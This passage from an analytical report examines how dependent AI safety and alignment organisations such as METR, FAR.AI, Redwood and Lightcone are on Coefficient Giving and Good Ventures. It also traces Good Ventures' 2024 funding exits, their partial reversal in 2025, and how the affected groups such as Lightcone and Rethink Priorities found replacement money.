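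Resolution will also become a small funder, because the base includes a budget for grants to outside alignment researchers and for shared infrastructure. Resolution would not count as an independent second funder for a researcher whom Coefficient Giving already supports.

### METR, which looked elsewhere

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which received money from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* records a grant in March 2022 and a general support grant of $1.25 million over two years that November. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the total for 2022 at about $1.5 million. The grants went to the whole centre, so they don't show how much the evaluation team got.

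METR's funding changed most in October 2024, when its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced money from that project, a collaborative funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR calls this its first "institutional-scale funding". As of November 2026, its website also lists as funders foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

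METR has many donors, and Coefficient Giving could be among them, because METR's list ends with "many others". Some of Dustin Moskovitz's money could also reach METR through SFF, which has recommended grants to METR and whose 2026 main round he partly funds. Coefficient Giving also supports the research institution RAND, METR's partner in the Audacious project. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million over three years for its work on the joint project, Canary.

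A group with many donors may still get most of its money from one of them. METR doesn't publish the size of each gift, so outsiders can't calculate its concentration index. The Audacious Project may well have provided most of METR's income for a year or two.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* claims that METR deliberately moved away from the dominant funder. METR explains its approach more generally in *Why donate?*, saying that relying on a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. Its strictest rules concern AI companies, whose models it tests, not philanthropists. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses their models for free.

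These rules have become stricter over time. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any gift made by or at the direction of an employee of a frontier AI company. Barnes had already said that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, given what AI companies pay. METR has therefore accepted a real financial cost, since it cannot take money from many of the people who are about to become rich enough to fund the field.

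### What the records show about other groups

For FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, the share of funding from a single source depends heavily on who counts as the funder. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* compiles $31.5 million in grants to the group from tax returns for 2022 to 2025. Good Ventures gave only $1.4 million of that directly, or 4 per cent. The two largest payers were the National Philanthropic Trust, with $14.6 million, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $10.8 million. Coefficient Giving's donors use accounts at both, as do many unrelated donors. If all the money from these three sources came on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, the share would be 85 per cent.

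The true figure is somewhere between 4 and 85 per cent, a range too wide to be useful. FAR.AI presents its funding as broad. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters for the group's 2025 commitments, with Coefficient Giving first, but doesn't give the amount each promised.

FAR.AI's yearly figures are also hard to match up. Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc* gives its 2024 income as $24.3 million, three times the $8.1 million that Kindora's *FAR AI INC* gives for 2023. But the grants that Grantable dates to 2024 total only $8.2 million. Most of the gap between the two 2024 figures is probably a single $14.4 million payment that appears under 2025 because the payer's financial year differs from FAR.AI's. The earliest income is in another charity's accounts. According to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*, the group spent most of 2022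 as a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, which handled the group's finances before FAR.AI incorporated.

Apollo Research, which launched in May 2023 with eight people, started with about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) adds that regrantors on its platform gave another $335,000 later that year. Manifund doesn't split the $2 million, so Open Philanthropy's share is unknown, but the two funders together supplied about 86 per cent of the money from these three sources. Manifund estimates that in 2026 Apollo raised about $20 million from investors for a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Few alignment groups have something to sell that would attract investors.

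A group that gets only a small share of its money from Open Philanthropy can still be at risk of closing. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $161,280 to Apart Research for its monthly research events, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* describes an appeal in which Apart tried to raise $954,800 in 21 days, enough to fund eight staff for about a year. The earlier grant would have covered only about 17 per cent of that budget. Apart was short of money from all sources, and it warned that it might have to shut down or shrink drastically.

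In the table below, a blank cell means that no reliable figure is available.

| Group | Started | Founding funder | Latest known share from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 2026 | Coefficient Giving | 100% (2026) | Resolution |
| Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute | 2026 | Coefficient Giving | | Coefficient Giving |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Open Philanthropy and SFF | | Manifund |
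| METR | 2023, as a separate body | | | METR |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | | 4–85% (2022–25) | Grantable |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Open Philanthropy | About 69% (2021–24) | ProPublica; *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | | Nearly half (2022–23) | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| Apart Research | | | | Longterm Wiki |

The figure for the Center for AI Safety is the least reliable of these. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives it without showing a calculation, and the essay is unreliable elsewhere. It says Coefficient Giving has distributed about $336 million across all causes since 2011, while Smith puts the total at $7 billion. Redwood's 69 per cent also relies on the essay for its numerator, but the two grants with separate sources alone put the share at 56 per cent or more.

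### How grant calls create dependence at birth

A founder whose first grant comes through a call for proposals starts with 100 per cent of the group's funding from one funder. This is hard to avoid, because one grant is often enough to hire a team, and seeking several more donors would take months when the group has no results to show them. The founder has also written the proposal around subjects that the funder chose, so it may need reworking before it suits another.

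Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety proposals offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki. The call probably helped new groups less than one would expect from its size. Open Philanthropy held new organisations to a higher standard than other applicants, and established groups also received funding. For example, Good Ventures lists a $1.1 million grant to Redwood under the call, for collaborations with outside researchers.

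Project Tailwind is aimed much more directly at founders. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for ambitious initiatives on problems "that no one owns". The blog Astral Codex Ten, which publicised the call, quotes a promise of more than the usual maximum for exceptional teams with a strong track record.

A group that took the largest pre-seed grant ($2 million over 18 months) and then the largest seed grant ($20 million over 36 months) could operate for four and a half years on grants recommended by one adviser, which is nearly all of its time as a young group. During the seed stage, it would need $6.7 million a year from other donors to reduce its main funder's share of its funding to half. That is more than the Transformative AI Fund, a smaller grantmaker that supports early projects, expects to give in total in 2026.

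When Coefficient Giving headhunts a founder, the dependence begins even earlier, with the idea for the group. Coefficient Giving particularly hopes that staff at frontier AI companies will leave to start their own projects. A founder recruited this way may never have spoken to another funder.

In its defence, Coefficient Giving reasonably argues that groups need time to hire and plan before they can make good use of the much larger philanthropic funding it expects to arrive. On this view, a group that starts now with one funder will be ready for several later. Many of these groups would also not exist without Coefficient Giving's funding.

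Tables of funding shares leave out the groups that Coefficient Giving turns down. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety platform that asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and did not get it. In a May 2026 postmortem, he described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He had lived on his savings through six-month application cycles. He has an obvious reason to blame the funder, and the refusal may have been justified. But his group depended heavily on Coefficient Giving's decision, even though the refused request would add nothing to the funder's measured share of the group's funding.

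### Does dependence fall as groups age?

There is little sign that a group's dependence falls just because it gets older. Redwood is the only group here with enough data to compare two periods. Open Philanthropy's first $9.4 million was about 68 per cent of Redwood's income in 2021, if Redwood recorded all of it that year. The rest of the roughly $25 million was about 71 per cent of its income from 2022 to 2024. The difference is well within the estimate's error, so the share was basically flat. It has probably risen since, because Coefficient Giving's new grants are much larger than anything Redwood received before.

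Epoch AI may be in a similar position. Its latest renewal from the adviser, $68 million over three years, is more than double the total it received from the adviser in the previous four years. The annual average has risen from less than $8.5 million to $22.7 million. Epoch is also roughly tripling its capacity, so its main funder's contribution may be growing about as fast as its budget. Even if Epoch has attracted new donors, its dependence may not have fallen by much.

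METR and Apollo seem to have become less dependent on a single funder, but each had a funding option that most alignment groups lack. METR's work is useful to governments and appeals to foundations outside the field, and Apollo could attract investors. Without such an option, an older group may still have no other funder to turn to, even if its track record is better than a new group's.

This evidence comes from a handful of groups that are probably not typical. Groups that failed for lack of a second funder are missing from the comparison, which makes new groups look more independent than they are on average. Groups with many donors also have more reason to publicize that. The latest tax returns for Redwood and FAR.AI cover 2024, before Coefficient Giving's largest grants. Redwood's 2025 return, which should include the $36 million, will show whether any other donor gave on a comparable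 scale.

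## What did Good Ventures stop funding in 2024, and why?

In June 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several small areas, including invertebrate welfare, wild animal welfare and parts of the community around LessWrong. It kept funding technical alignment research, so most alignment groups lost no funding directly. But they saw their main funder drop some of its grantees for reasons that, by its own account, did not reflect the value of those grantees' work.

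### The announcement

Good Ventures wrote that it would exit "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme, and it generally planned to keep increasing its giving in existing areas. By default, it would not expand into new causes in the near term. It had already notified the grantees immediately affected, and it apologised to them. Good Ventures made the decision itself, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff.

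Good Ventures said it made the cuts because it had stretched itself too thin. It had added many areas in a couple of years as it worked towards a pace of giving that would use up its founders' fortune in their lifetimes. Each new cause and sub-cause took significant time and energy from its leaders, which it had not planned for. The leaders now wanted fewer strategies, and ones they felt "more bought in" on. Good Ventures acknowledged that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded, and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

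The sums were small for Good Ventures. One participant in a later forum discussion estimated that it gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, which would put the exits below $30 million a year. But a group that gets all its income from Good Ventures loses all of it when Good Ventures exits the group's sub-cause, however small that sub-cause is.

The percentages also leave out funding that Good Ventures had not yet begun. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore a new focus area, digital minds research, which studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Good Ventures decided not to fund it. That decision could leave a would-be founder without a first grant, but it would add little or nothing to the 5 per cent.

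### Which areas were affected?

The announcement didn't name the sub-causes, and there seems to be no official list. When people asked for specifics on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz replied that any further information would give critics more to attack. He later said he meant critics within effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, who wanted to debate exactly which work was excluded. The list below therefore relies on grantees, forum discussions and later statements from Open Philanthropy.

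There is good evidence that Good Ventures stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. In the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a contributor described losses at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, and said that funding for these areas had supported much of the group's work over the previous 18 months. Moskovitz used insect welfare as an example of work he wasn't convinced by. Another participant said that the total budget for farm animal welfare did not change and that the money would go to other work in the same area.

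Alexander Berger named only one affected area, digital minds research, when he shared the announcement on the forum. The contributor who wrote about Rethink Priorities thought the group had also lost significant funding for this research, but called that estimate speculative.

Habryka wrote in Lightcone's fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum, no longer received any money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Habryka's understanding that Good Ventures' money could not go to projects involved in almost any amount of "rationality community building", even if this was only a fraction of an organisation's work. The rationality community is a loose network of people, many of them LessWrong readers, who try to reason more accurately and who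 took an early interest in AI risk. Habryka was unsure exactly where the limits were, but Moskovitz confirmed the main point when he wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community.

The evidence on right-of-centre AI policy is the most disputed. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy didn't want to fund any policy work even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. He added that he was partly speculating and more likely than usual to be getting things wrong (*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*). One respondent wrote "This is false" without giving evidence.

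Others looked for counterexamples. Open Philanthropy had made three grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, for immigration policy. In 2021 it had supported a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union. These grants show that it had not always avoided the right, but none concerned AI policy, and the 2021 grant is little evidence of what Good Ventures would fund three years later. Another participant had a language model search Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and concluded that there were no public counterexamples. That search is also weak evidence, because the participant thought one of the model's answers was poor and the change was less than a year old.

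The best evidence comes from a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, who wrote that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The boundaries of this restriction were fuzzy, but the grantmaker thought it was far narrower than Habryka had claimed. Open Philanthropy also regularly recommended such work to other donors. So Good Ventures did restrict its funding, though it probably didn't rule out everything right of centre.

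| Area | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertebrate welfare | Account of Rethink Priorities' losses; Moskovitz | Strong | No announced change |
| Wild animal welfare | Account of Rethink Priorities' losses; another forum participant | Fairly strong | No announced change |
| Digital minds research | Berger | Strong, but Good Ventures declined to enter this area rather than leaving it | Open to recommendations |
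| Rationality community-building | Habryka; Moskovitz | Strong, but with unclear boundaries | No announced change |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Open Philanthropy grantmaker | Strong for "some kinds", weak for a general ban | Wider range, case by case |
| Some macrostrategy (research on humanity's long-run direction) | Open Philanthropy's 2025 update | Indirect | Wider range, case by case |
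| Gene editing in animals | One forum participant | Weak | No announced change |

### Technical alignment research was not among the exits

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, according to Berger. He thought this pace was too slow, and blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, not any limit set by Good Ventures. Moskovitz wrote that AI safety deserved more of his attention and energy at that time, and that he already felt "more than fully occupied" with it. Good Ventures stopped funding some areas partly to make room for this work.

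But a group that worked on AI safety could still lose its funding if it fell under one of the other exclusions. Lightcone lost its funding even though it also runs the AI Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. If Habryka described the rule correctly, a technical group that ran rationality workshops on the side might have become ineligible too. It is unclear whether Good Ventures ever applied the rule to such a group.

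### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz's main explanation, in the comments under Berger's post, was that he was short of attention and energy, not money. While Good Ventures was expanding, its capital felt nearly infinite, and he and his colleagues assumed their other resources were too. But almost every cause took some of his energy, which he found harder to give when he lacked conviction.

His example was insect welfare. He had thought about it for a long time and could still imagine being convinced, but he would have preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take over. Its cost was small but growing, and there were more and more small areas like it. He had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much".

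One participant asked why a digital minds grant should take more of Good Ventures' attention than a technical AI safety grant. The announcement does not address this, but Moskovitz answered it indirectly in his comments. He said that he felt responsible for what his money supported, and that some grants caused him much more trouble than others.

Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco politics. In 2019 Good Ventures had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney, although the grant was for unrelated work. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city held the connection against him, and a public clarification helped only a little. He had once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker so that others would make the decisions, but he agreed with his team that critics would still hold him responsible.

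This mattered to him regardless of what critics thought. He did not want to learn that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed.

Many readers concluded that he was mainly worried about public relations. He called this too narrow, saying he also had to consider energy, attention, stress and political influence, which he described as "more finite than capital". For example, he was anxious about retribution for his national political work, though he believed in that work. He wrote that when Good Ventures pulled back, it focused on areas where its conviction was low and the potential for pain was highest. This explains the choice of areas much better than the announcement's general point about being overstretched.

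It also fits what Good Ventures kept funding. Another participant pointed out that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned areas Good Ventures still funded, especially AI risk. Moskovitz agreed that the bad press would continue, but thought funding fewer areas would reduce it. A donor who cared only about his reputation would probably have cut AI safety first, but Moskovitz accepted the bad press because he believed in the work.

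His explanation for dropping digital minds research is less clear. He first suggested that the research encouraged people to think worries about AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He then withdrew the comment because he felt readers had misunderstood it. He said his moral concern did include digital minds, and that he hoped another donor would fund the research and handle the public discussion around it. Good Ventures' leaders may well have lacked the time for this, but that doesn't show that digital minds would have taken more of their time than other subjects they kept funding.

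### Habryka's reading and Moskovitz's reply

Habryka thought the announcement misdescribed the policy. Based on an email he had received and what he had heard from others, he believed that Good Ventures was blacklisting particular methods, associations and conclusions, even among people who shared its aims, as well as cutting the number of its priorities. His main evidence was that Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend a grant to his own organization, Lightcone, even though it worked on AI risk, which was still a priority for Good Ventures. He wanted Open Philanthropy to judge Lightcone by its effect on that risk.

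Moskovitz initially took this as an accusation of lying, which Habryka said he hadn't intended. Good Ventures had first tried to exclude individual grants, but Moskovitz conceded that he could not tell when making a grant whether he would later object to the outcome. He also did not know all the grantees or trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough. He therefore thought "broad strokes" were necessary. He preferred to give up some potential value, even though he thought funding the community might do more good than harm on average.

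He also objected to the rationality community itself, which he thought welcomed people with the most fringe opinions as long as they held at least one true contrarian view. Habryka replied that the community was very selective about whom it respected, but didn't dismiss people on one subject because of their opinions on another.

Habryka eventually called Moskovitz's summary reasonable, though he still thought Berger's post should have been more open about the blacklist. So they largely agreed about what Good Ventures had done to the rationality community, but disagreed about whether a donor should exclude a whole community, including projects that might do a lot of good. "Blacklist" is a fair word for that exclusion, but it fits insect welfare much less well, because Moskovitz doubted the value of that work compared with helping chickens, cows or pigs.

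Habryka made a broader claim a year later on a podcast, which TimothyTelleenLawton (2025) summarises in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He said Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and this tightly limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a good project's reputational risk now had to be obviously low, not just low, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. TimothyTelleenLawton warns that the podcast is "pretty one sided".

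Some of this is plausible, since Moskovitz said he had no time to assess each grantee. But the evidence that staff couldn't argue for exceptions comes from Habryka, who was outside the organisation and had lost its support. The grantmaker on the AI governance team, by contrast, described Good Ventures as among the most open and flexible of the AI funders that Open Philanthropy advised. Both accounts could be right if most other donors were even more restrictive.

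### What Berger expected to change

Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it better. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for recommending grants that could use up Good Ventures' limited attention. This affects grants well beyond the exited sub-causes, because an investigator who expects a grant to need a lot of explaining now has a reason not to recommend it.

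Asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective, Berger said that its staff had never had complete freedom but would now face somewhat more constraints. He confirmed that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy when weighing the costs and benefits of this decision. Habryka predicted that staff would expect a huge shift and would say they could no longer make a non-trivial part of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the part was non-trivial but said that whether the shift was "huge" was a judgement call.

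Berger's warning about "structural risk" applied particularly to global catastrophic risks, the part of the portfolio that includes AI safety. He argued that more donors would make funding more stable because they would replace some of the money if Good Ventures left. They would also reduce the time and energy Good Ventures had to spend as a disproportionately large funder, which might make it less likely to leave.

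He said that Open Philanthropy was still willing to work on the dropped areas if other donors wanted to pay. A pseudonymous participant claimed that staff had instead heard that the organisation was no longer doing this work, and suspected that some of its leaders agreed with the exits. The participant named no sources and later accepted that Open Philanthropy was more open to such work than it had seemed.

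The AI governance grantmaker later reported that, within a year, Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks. Some of the money went to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. But these donors declined most of the recommendations they received, so a group could not count on them to replace a lost grant.

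### The partial reversal of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now open to supporting its recommendations on digital minds research. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, but only case by case for now. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, because it was increasingly working with other donors and could direct promising opportunities to them.

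The update did not explain why Good Ventures had changed its mind. It also did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationality community, so those exits presumably still stood. Even for digital minds research, Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which team would handle the grants or whether to open a public call for applications. A founder who wanted to start a digital minds group in June 2024 would have waited about 15 months for Good Ventures to consider the subject, longer than a one-year founding grant lasts.

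## What happened to the groups that lost the money?

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, seems to be the only group working on AI risk that has published a detailed account of losing Good Ventures' money. It survived on individual donations and income from its conference venue, but twice came within a month of running out of cash. Rethink Priorities found a new funder for its insect research within months, but not for its other affected animal work. Nobody seems to have documented a technical alignment group losing support because of Good Ventures' 2024 exit.

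| Group | Income lost | Notice | What replaced it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $1.3 million a year, roughly 40 per cent of what it needed from donors in 2025 | Perhaps a year | Individual donors, SFF and venue income | Open, with little in reserve |
| Rethink Priorities | Not published, but it had paid for much of the group's recent work | Unclear | The Navigation Fund, for insects only | Insect funding due to end with the year |
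| Digital minds groups | Mostly grants they never got | Not applicable | A Longview call for proposals; Good Ventures again since October 2025 | More funders than in 2024 |
| Right-of-centre AI policy groups | Unknown | Unknown | Other donors, in some cases | No named group has described a loss |

### Lightcone's losses before the 2024 exit

Lightcone's yearly budget fell from about $8 million to about $3 million, as Habryka explained in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. The fall came in 2023, before Good Ventures announced its exit, and some of it was probably due to the end of a building project. Lightcone had bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and renovated it as a conference venue called Lighthaven. Excluding construction, Lightcone spent about $2.3 million a year on average between 2020 and early 2023.

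Lightcone lost one of its three largest funders when FTX collapsed. The FTX estate then sued Lightcone, which gave back about half of what it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15 per cent on legal fees. Habryka wrote that the case took most of his energy in 2023.

Open Philanthropy also cut its support for Lightcone that year. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) lists two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else Lightcone did. So Open Philanthropy stopped supporting most of Lightcone's programmes, including its grantmaking tools, about a year before Good Ventures ruled out funding any part of the organisation.

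This earlier cut looks like an ordinary judgement about what was worth funding, since the staff had evidence that people valued LessWrong more than Lightcone's other work. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed people it thought were doing good work in its priority areas and asked what had helped them. LessWrong came up about 40 times, not counting mentions of its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, while Lightcone's other work came up about 15 times.

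LessWrong did even better in an earlier survey, from 2020. Open Philanthropy estimated that LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours. Only one programme in the table cost less per unit, and volunteers did most of its work. The table covered only a few organisations, partly because Open Philanthropy chose those whose budgets were easy to find. Habryka published these results in a fundraising appeal, so he had a reason to pick flattering ones. But they come from the funder's own research, and they suggest that the 2024 exit ended support for the part of Lightcone that the adviser had recently chosen to keep.

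### How much the exit cost Lightcone

The LessWrong grant was worth about $1.3 million a year. At the end of 2024, Lightcone expected to need about $3 million from donors over the next twelve months and about $2 million a year after that. A renewal at the same level would have covered 43 per cent of the need in the first year and 65 per cent in later years.

Habryka's own estimate sounds much worse. He wrote that, compared with 2022, Lightcone was left with about a sixth of its funding. This treats the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF as three equal funders. The first two were gone, and Lightcone could expect only half of the usual money from the third:

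1 − ⅓ (FTX) − ⅓ (Open Philanthropy) − ⅙ (half of SFF) = ⅙

Good Ventures is responsible for at most one of those thirds, and Open Philanthropy had already given up part of it in 2023. Habryka called the estimate extremely rough, but it still shows how a group with three large funders, which would have looked fairly safe in 2022, could lose most of its income within two years.

Lightcone lost half of its SFF money because of its settlement with the FTX estate. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, and an organisation linked to SFF had provided the $1.7 million Lightcone needed to settle. In return, Tallinn would pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations. About half of SFF's recommenders also couldn't vote on Lightcone, because they were friends with its staff and SFF is strict about conflicts of interest.

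Lightcone had a similar problem with the Long-Term Future Fund. It had never applied for a grant there because Habryka was a part-time fund manager. In a small field, the people who know a group well enough to fund it may have to stay out of the decision.

Lightcone probably had reasonable notice, but it had no reserve. Good Ventures told the affected grantees before its announcement in June 2024, and the last LessWrong grant was for two years from 2023. If the term began when Open Philanthropy made the grant, perhaps a year was left. On 30 November 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to need $250,000 a month, so it had enough for about 24 days. It had lasted that long only by postponing a $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven from November to March. It also owned a neighbouring building worth about $1 million, but banks were reluctant to lend against it.

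### What replaced the money

The first replacement donations arrived in 2023, after FTX collapsed and Open Philanthropy narrowed its support. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave Lightcone $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. These gifts kept Lightcone open, but they came before the 2024 exit and so were not a response to it.

That response was the public appeal of late 2024. Lightcone asked for $3 million and had raised just over $2 million when the drive ended. More donations came in during the year, and in the end they almost exactly matched what Lightcone used up in 2025:

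| Use of donations in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Interest postponed from 2024 | $1.0 million |
| Lighthaven's running loss | $0.4 million |
| **Total** | **$3.1 million** |

Lighthaven helped a great deal. It took in about $1.8 million in 2024 and $3.2 million in 2025, when it nearly covered its costs, including interest. Few alignment groups own anything that could earn this much. But about $1.2 million of the 2025 income came from one client, the research training programme MATS, which was about to move to its own premises. Lighthaven's other clients include many nonprofits in the same field, so some of the rent may well come from grants that Coefficient Giving recommended.

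Lightcone also came to rely heavily on Tallinn. He holds the mortgage on Lighthaven, on which Lightcone owes $1 million in interest a year, and he helped pay the FTX settlement. He is also the main donor behind SFF, the only one left of Lightcone's three big funders. Longterm Wiki lists SFF's 2025 recommendation as $1,311,000, split into $661,000 and $650,000. The second part is exactly a quarter of $2.6 million, so it is probably SFF's offer to match the first $2.6 million Lightcone raised from others at 25 cents per dollar. Tallinn's deduction halved both parts, which cut the match to 12.5 cents and the total to at most about $655,000, less than a year's interest on the mortgage.

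By late 2025 Lightcone again had less than a month of runway. Habryka wrote that it needed about $2 million to carry on as before. If it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more, he expected to close Lightcone, sell Lighthaven and find a new home for LessWrong's archive. In June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations, only $57,155 above the $1.4 million threshold. The true total was probably higher, because SFF's match would add about $180,000 and some donors may have given by other routes. Lightcone stayed open and launched a new grant scheme the following month.

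Individual donors can be as unpredictable as foundations, though each one matters less. *my 2025 donations so far* (2025) reports a $100,000 gift to Lightcone, made largely out of respect for Habryka's judgement. When Lightcone appealed again at the end of 2025, someone who had given $100,000 in the previous drive (possibly the same donor) decided not to repeat the gift. That donor still admired LessWrong but was unenthusiastic about most of the newer projects. Losing $100,000 would remove about 5 per cent of a $2 million budget, many times less than Lightcone lost when Open Philanthropy stopped funding it.

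Raising money in public has its own drawbacks. The 2025 appeal ran to almost 15,000 words. Lightcone had to defend salaries that averaged about $230,000, and one reader suggested cutting them in half. Others wanted it to split up or to stop adding features to LessWrong. A single funder's investigator might ask the same questions only once, in private.

The money shortage also held back some work that could have made the field less dependent on Good Ventures. Lightcone had built much of the software behind SFF's grant rounds, which have distributed over $100 million. Habryka wrote that Lightcone did less of this work in 2025 than in earlier years, largely because nobody was paying for it.

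Lightcone's survival is weak evidence that an ordinary alignment group would survive the same loss. Lightcone runs LessWrong, which had about 4.2 million users in 2025, and could put a fundraising thermometer on the site's front page. It also had wealthy supporters, a lender willing to wait and a building to rent out. A three-year-old laboratory with eight researchers is unlikely to have any of these.

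### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities is an example of how a funder's exit can leave one part of an organisation safe for a while and another with nothing. Its researchers study many subjects, and the funding it lost, which was for work on invertebrates and wild animals, had paid for publications on shrimp and farmed insects, among other work. The share of its income that this funding made up is not public. It is also unclear how much of the existing grant money was left when Good Ventures told it about the decision.

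The Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, agreed to fund the insect welfare work through 2026. That was a good outcome for the insect team, because two years is as long as many ordinary grants. But a few months after the exit, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the other invertebrate projects and the wild animal projects had no secure funding, and worried most about what would happen after the next year or two. By that account, the insect team's funding ends after 2026, so the team will soon need a renewal or yet another funder.

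McCaleb was a second donor to both groups. He gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023, and his foundation then replaced Good Ventures as the funder of Rethink Priorities' insect work. A rationalist web forum and an insect welfare team are very different organisations, yet both relied on him, which suggests that very few people were available to fill gaps of this size.

The animal cases help explain what can happen after a funder withdraws, but they are weak evidence about alignment. In 2024, wild animal researchers whom Good Ventures dropped had few other large funders to approach, while most alignment researchers could still seek money from Good Ventures.

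### Digital minds and AI policy

Digital minds research is harder to follow because Good Ventures mostly declined to start funding it, so most groups had no lost grant to report. Rethink Priorities may be a partial exception, if the forum contributor was right to suspect that its digital sentience research lost funding. It raised some money to make up for this but had no long-term funding commitments at the time.

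There seems to be no public record of a lost grant for Eleos AI Research, a small nonprofit that studies the possible sentience and welfare of AI systems. The decision may still have affected it, because Good Ventures might otherwise have become its largest funder. Good Ventures might also have turned it down anyway.

The field had more funding options by 2026. Good Ventures reopened the subject in October 2025, and Longview Philanthropy ran a broad call for digital minds proposals, open until 10 July 2026, that offered money for projects, research fellowships and people who wanted to move into the field. A researcher who already had a salary could have waited two years for this, but a founder who needed a first grant in 2024 would probably have taken another job.

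No right-of-centre AI policy group seems to have described its own losses. Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaker didn't name the organisations that other donors had taken over funding, so it isn't possible to trace what happened to any one policy group. Such groups may prefer to keep quiet, because publicising the loss would reveal to their political allies that they had once relied on a prominent Democratic donor.

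### Did any technical alignment group lose support?

There is no documented case of an alignment laboratory losing the money, as one would expect, because the funder's exit did not extend to technical alignment research. The closest case is Lightcone, which is not a laboratory but runs the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers publish work that often appears nowhere else. Lightcone also gives a few alignment researchers a permanent base at Lighthaven.

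If Lightcone had closed, those researchers would have lost a publisher and a workplace without ever having had a grant from Good Ventures. The exit did not affect alignment groups' own funding, but it threatened services they used, a risk that a table of grants would not have shown. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for bringing people and knowledge into AI safety.

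The lack of documented cases is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Most groups that post publicly about losing money are still trying to raise some. A two-person project that quietly shut down in 2024 had little reason to post, and a founder who read the announcement and never applied had nothing to report. A group still hoping for a grant from Open Philanthropy would have been unwise to complain about it.

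Manifund was one of the few groups to say anything. A member of its team wrote that neither Manifund nor its two sister projects, the prediction market Manifold and the festival Manifest, had ever received money from Open Philanthropy. The writer guessed that Open Philanthropy at first found them too hard to assess and later thought they were too great a reputational risk, partly because of speakers at the festival. This is speculation by a disappointed party. But if it is right, the concerns that ended Lightcone's funding also kept other groups from getting any, and those groups would never appear in a list of exits.

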